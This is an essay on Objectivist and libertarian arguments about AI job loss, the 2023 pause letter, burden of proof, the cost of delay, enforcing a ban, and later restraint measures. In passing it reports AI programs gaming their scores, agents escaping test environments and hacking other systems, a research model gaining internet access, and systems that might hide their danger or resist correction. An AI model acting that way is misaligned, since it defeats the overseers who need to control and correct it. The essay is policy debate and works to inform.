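At the 2022 Atlas Society panel, Tracinski accepted that AI would make jobs more demanding. He said people who shuffle papers would have to move up to conceptual and creative work, and everyone would have to keep learning for life. However, many professionals learn judgement by first doing routine work under supervision. If employers automate that work and stop hiring beginners, it is unclear where the next generation of experienced workers will come from. Stephen Hicks was more worried than Tracinski about the transition.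 He cited a McKinsey estimate that technology had created 2.6 jobs for every one it destroyed since about 1880, but he expected a "huge number of people" to fail to adapt and to become a political force.

### If machines can do the new jobs too

Forecasts of mass unemployment have a poor record. Tracinski recalled an article from around 2016 predicting that self-driving trucks would put every American truck driver out of work within two to ten years, which did not happen. Later predictions are broader. Newport recounts in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI will automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI predicted human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, a period that has not yet ended. Newport adds that some AI leaders have begun to back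 away from such predictions. Martin Ford still argues, in In These Times' *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, that AI will disrupt virtually every profession.

The historical pattern lasted because displaced workers could move to tasks that machines couldn't do. Tracinski's account of automation gives a reason to think this could change. At the 2022 panel he described a progression from the power loom, which an engineer designs for one task, to the programmable cutting machine, which makes a new shape once someone writes the code. He called AI a possible "general purpose technology", meaning one that changes the whole economy, as electricity did, and thought it would lead to machines that write their own code and learn new tasks. But such machines may also learn the new jobs that AI creates.

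Tracinski thinks the need for conceptual thought will prevent this, because he expects people to go on deciding what AI should do and why. His economic forecast therefore depends on his view of the mind, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against any general claim that machines can't do abstract work. Even if people keep the job of setting goals, it could employ far fewer of them, just as one person can tend machines that weave hundreds of bolts of cloth.

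Other reasons to expect human work to last are better. Google's James Manyika told Platformer that it is much easier to automate a task than a job, since most jobs combine many different tasks. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that the "last mile" of human labour will be hard to automate. Tracinski's point about scarcity is another reason. Computing power and energy are limited, so even if machines were better at everything, their owners would gain most by using them where their advantage is greatest and paying people to do some of the rest.

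That argument shows that people could still find something to sell, but not that they could earn enough to live on. An older Econlib essay considers whether Say's law offers reassurance about robots, then discusses what happened to horses. Horses could still pull carts after engines became cheap, but for most purposes their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

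## The case against pauses and precautionary rules

If automation makes people richer, as Tracinski expects, a pause would delay those gains, and its supporters need to show that it would prevent something worse. Tracinski has no known article on the open letter, Yudkowsky's essay or any proposal to regulate AI. But he has since written about the people who fear AI, and other writers with views similar to his have argued directly against a pause.

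### Tracinski on the "doomsday cult"

Tracinski (2024) begins *The AI Doomsday Cult* with a theory of consciousness. The article first appeared in his newsletter, and the Atlas Society reposted it in September 2024, about eighteen months after the letter. He traces much of the fear of AI, and much of the excitement, to "representationalism", the view that consciousness is a stream of images or data on a kind of internal video screen. He argues that anyone who believes this will find it plausible that a chatbot could become conscious by taking in text from the internet. He repeats his own view that consciousness requires direct contact with the world, and refers readers to his earlier essay on why robots won't eat us. That essay predates the letter, so he evidently hadn't changed his mind.

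He then turns to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Citing another writer's long investigation, he reports that the movement attracted people with causes such as global poverty and then led them towards AI doom. His main example is Leverage Research, which ran psychological experiments on its own members. One former member, Zoe Curzi, wrote that she spent many months there in near-constant terror. Tracinski calls the group a cult. He thinks altruism makes people vulnerable to such treatment because it teaches them to subordinate their own minds and well-being to other people's demands, and that belief in a coming apocalypse makes them even more vulnerable.

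Leverage's treatment of its members has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. The cult explanation also doesn't fit many of the people who signed the letter. Andrew Yang was one of them, according to the libertarian magazine Reason, and in 2021 Tracinski used him as his example of someone too utopian about robots.

Tracinski makes a better point about the "Rationalists", an overlapping community whose stated goal is to help people reason well. He accuses them of relying on a "floating chain of deductions" instead of grounding their views in reality. This criticizes the argument itself, since Yudkowsky does reason about machines that nobody has built yet.

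The article doesn't argue for or against any AI law. At The Atlas Society's 2022 panel, Tracinski said that the people to fear are those who build and use the machines. That view is more consistent with laws against harmful uses of AI than with limits on training.

### Two allied arguments from 2023

Ronald Bailey, Reason's science correspondent, answered the letter the day after Yudkowsky's essay appeared. In *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, Bailey (2023) objected to the letter's precautionary rule for powerful systems, which he thought demanded nearly perfect foresight. He argued that people advance by trial and error and will have to do the same with AI. He also thought a pause wouldn't work.

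The print version in Reason, *Don't Pause A.I. Research* (2023), adds a list of failed predictions. S. Dillon Ripley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, forecast that 75% of all living animal species would be extinct before 2000. In 2002 the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences that might include human extinction. Bailey concludes that people should be skeptical of fears about AI.

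The Ayn Rand Institute, a separate organisation from the Atlas Society, took a harder line. It argued that doomsday fears are arbitrary and therefore need no rebuttal. In Objectivism, a claim is arbitrary if nobody has offered any evidence for it, as when a stranger announces that an invisible dragon will destroy Paris. Leonard Peikoff, Rand's heir, taught that people shouldn't even call such a claim possible, because possibility also requires some evidence.

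Bailey's argument can survive some evidence of danger, because a poor record of predictions only makes the next prediction less likely to be right. The institute's argument is more vulnerable to such evidence. By 2023, developers had already documented programs that raised their scores in ways nobody intended, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed AI agents doing something similar on a large scale. An Objectivist could reasonably reply that no one has shown how a break-in would lead to extinction, but that reply would be a rebuttal, which the institute had said was unnecessary.

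### Who has to prove what

Whichever side carries the burden of proof is likely to lose, because developers can't prove that a new system will never do serious harm, and critics can't prove that it will cause a catastrophe before one happens.

The letter's signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would need safety protocols that made AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard a prosecutor must meet in a criminal trial. Opponents of precaution complain that such rules treat innovators as guilty until proven innocent. The signatories asked for a halt of "at least" six months, and if no protocol can meet their standard, the halt has no obvious end. The laboratories might instead agree on weak protocols and announce that they had met the standard.

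Yudkowsky argues that the burden should fall on developers because nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. He adds in TIME that nobody can calculate in advance what will happen and when, so a laboratory could run the fatal trial thinking it was an ordinary one.

His point also weakens the list of failed prophecies. Nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so every past prediction of it must have failed, whether the danger was large or small. Some other prophecies fail because people act on them. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments later agreed to phase those gases out.

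Bailey's method still works for most of the harm AI does. When a chatbot invents references, it embarrasses its users, and its makers can improve it. Yudkowsky's objection applies only to a system capable enough to prevent people from correcting it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether smaller failures will come first, and whether they will resemble the large one closely enough for developers to learn how to avoid it. If both are true, governments can reasonably wait for evidence of harm. But a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop would give them no warning.

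A person can take this danger seriously without being hostile to technology. Jason Crawford, whose Roots of Progress Tracinski recommends to his readers, wants faster progress and also thinks AI risk deserves attention. He regards safety as part of progress. An engineer who makes aeroplanes less likely to crash has improved them, and a laboratory that learns to contain its models has likewise advanced AI. This doesn't show that a pause is a good way to learn, since engineers often need to build and test a system to find out how it fails.

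### What delay costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a delay. If the delay does harm D and lowers the chance of catastrophe by r, its expected benefit is r × 1,000D, which is greater than D whenever r is more than 1/1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. A delay that cut the risk from 2% to 1.8% would have an expected benefit of twice its harm, while one that cut it only to 1.95% would have half.

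A ratio of 1,000 is plausible. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths, and the death of all 8 billion people alive would be about 1,300 times worse. A delay has to reduce the risk more for someone who expects more good from AI. If they expect it to prevent half of all deaths, the ratio is about 270, and the delay has to cut the risk by almost 0.4 percentage points.

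Counting all the people who might live in the future makes extinction far worse and brings the required reduction in risk close to zero. The blogger Vivek Haldar objects to this kind of reasoning in *AI doomers will doom us*, where he accuses Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of being comfortable with massive suffering today if it reduces the chance of extinction by even a tiny amount. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on a tiny probability and an enormous future, because that combination can justify almost any sacrifice. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is the most likely result of continuing as before.

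The two sides would put very different numbers into the calculation:

- Scott Alexander's lower estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is one in five. At a ratio of 1,000, a delay would pay if it removed more than one two-hundredth of that risk.
- Tracinski would presumably put r at zero, because he thinks machines cannot have hostile motives.
- Bailey expects a pause to fail, so he could accept that the risk is real and still put r near zero.
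- Yudkowsky puts the risk very high, but he thinks safety work could take decades. He should therefore expect little from six months alone.

In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz valued the six-month pause mainly as a symbol and a precedent. Most of the benefit would then come from later decisions, which are even harder to estimate. A pause could also increase the risk if careful developers stopped and careless ones caught up.

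Researchers could narrow some of these differences by studying whether models resist correction and whether extra time leads to better safety methods. But Tracinski would probably object to the calculation itself. In his 2024 article he criticises utilitarianism for sacrificing individuals to the "aggregate utility" of society, as judged by society's self-appointed spokespeople.

An appeal to individual rights doesn't settle the matter in his favour, though. Objectivists want government to protect people from physical force, and someone who stores explosives in a terraced house endangers the neighbours before anything goes off. Most people would let the police step in. A believer in rights still has to decide how much danger one person may impose on others without their consent, and for AI that depends on the same disputed probability.

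### What force a ban requires

Haldar also argues that enforcing a moratorium would require a global authority to look into every data centre, and that companies and private citizens would end up living under an all-seeing police state. He asks readers to set AI aside and consider the precedent this would create.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he proposed an international agreement, similar to those restricting nuclear and biological weapons, and that a state enforcing a treaty is different from a person calling for violence. They are right to correct people who accused him of inciting attacks, but his plan still involves force, including airstrikes on data centres in countries that refuse to comply.

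A ban needs more surveillance when people can easily hide what it forbids. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could begin with a few chipmakers and the largest data centres, and leave ordinary computers alone.

Haldar's worry becomes more serious the longer a ban lasts. Each time governments lowered Yudkowsky's cap on computing power, they would have to inspect more sites, perhaps including universities and small companies. An indefinite ban would probably be much more intrusive after twenty years than at the start, and a government that had built an inspection system to enforce it might find other uses for that system.

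Together, Bailey's and Haldar's arguments present a dilemma for supporters of a pause, because developers can ignore a voluntary one and a compulsory one may require powers that a free society shouldn't grant. Companies and governments have since tried several measures between these extremes.

### Restraint since 2023

No industry-wide pause followed the letter. Elon Musk, one of its best-known signatories, told a technology conference in France that June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to put his view on the record (Fortune, 2023). Bailey was right that the request wouldn't work. But because nobody stopped, the episode provides no evidence of what would have been lost by stopping.

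Some campaigners later replaced the time limit with conditions. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right, which also makes it harder to attribute the fear to a cult. The requirement for public buy-in is more demanding than the 2023 letter's rule, because a developer could satisfy every scientist and still fail to persuade the public. An Objectivist would object that rights shouldn't depend on popularity.

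The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked for less. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, and did not ask any company to slow down at that point. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause". Preparing the means to slow down is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so someone who thinks the risk is small could still support their request.

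OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

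A leading company can therefore stop work on its strongest models and start again within two weeks. The September pause is also an example of the trial and error that Bailey defended, since OpenAI found a fault, stopped, and changed how it works. But OpenAI chose when to stop and resume, and its competitors didn't have to join. A six-month halt across the industry would cost far more and be much harder to verify.

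Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able, without a company's consent, to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). This shows that legislators can create a strong regulator without banning frontier training. It is less certain that the regulator can prevent accidents inside a laboratory. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such testing as research, The Next Web reported in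 October. It is too early to know what enforcement will cost developers or their customers.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would make existing systems illegal. To stop superintelligence before it exists, legislators have to ban its precursors, and a broad definition of those will cover products people already use. In November, Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.
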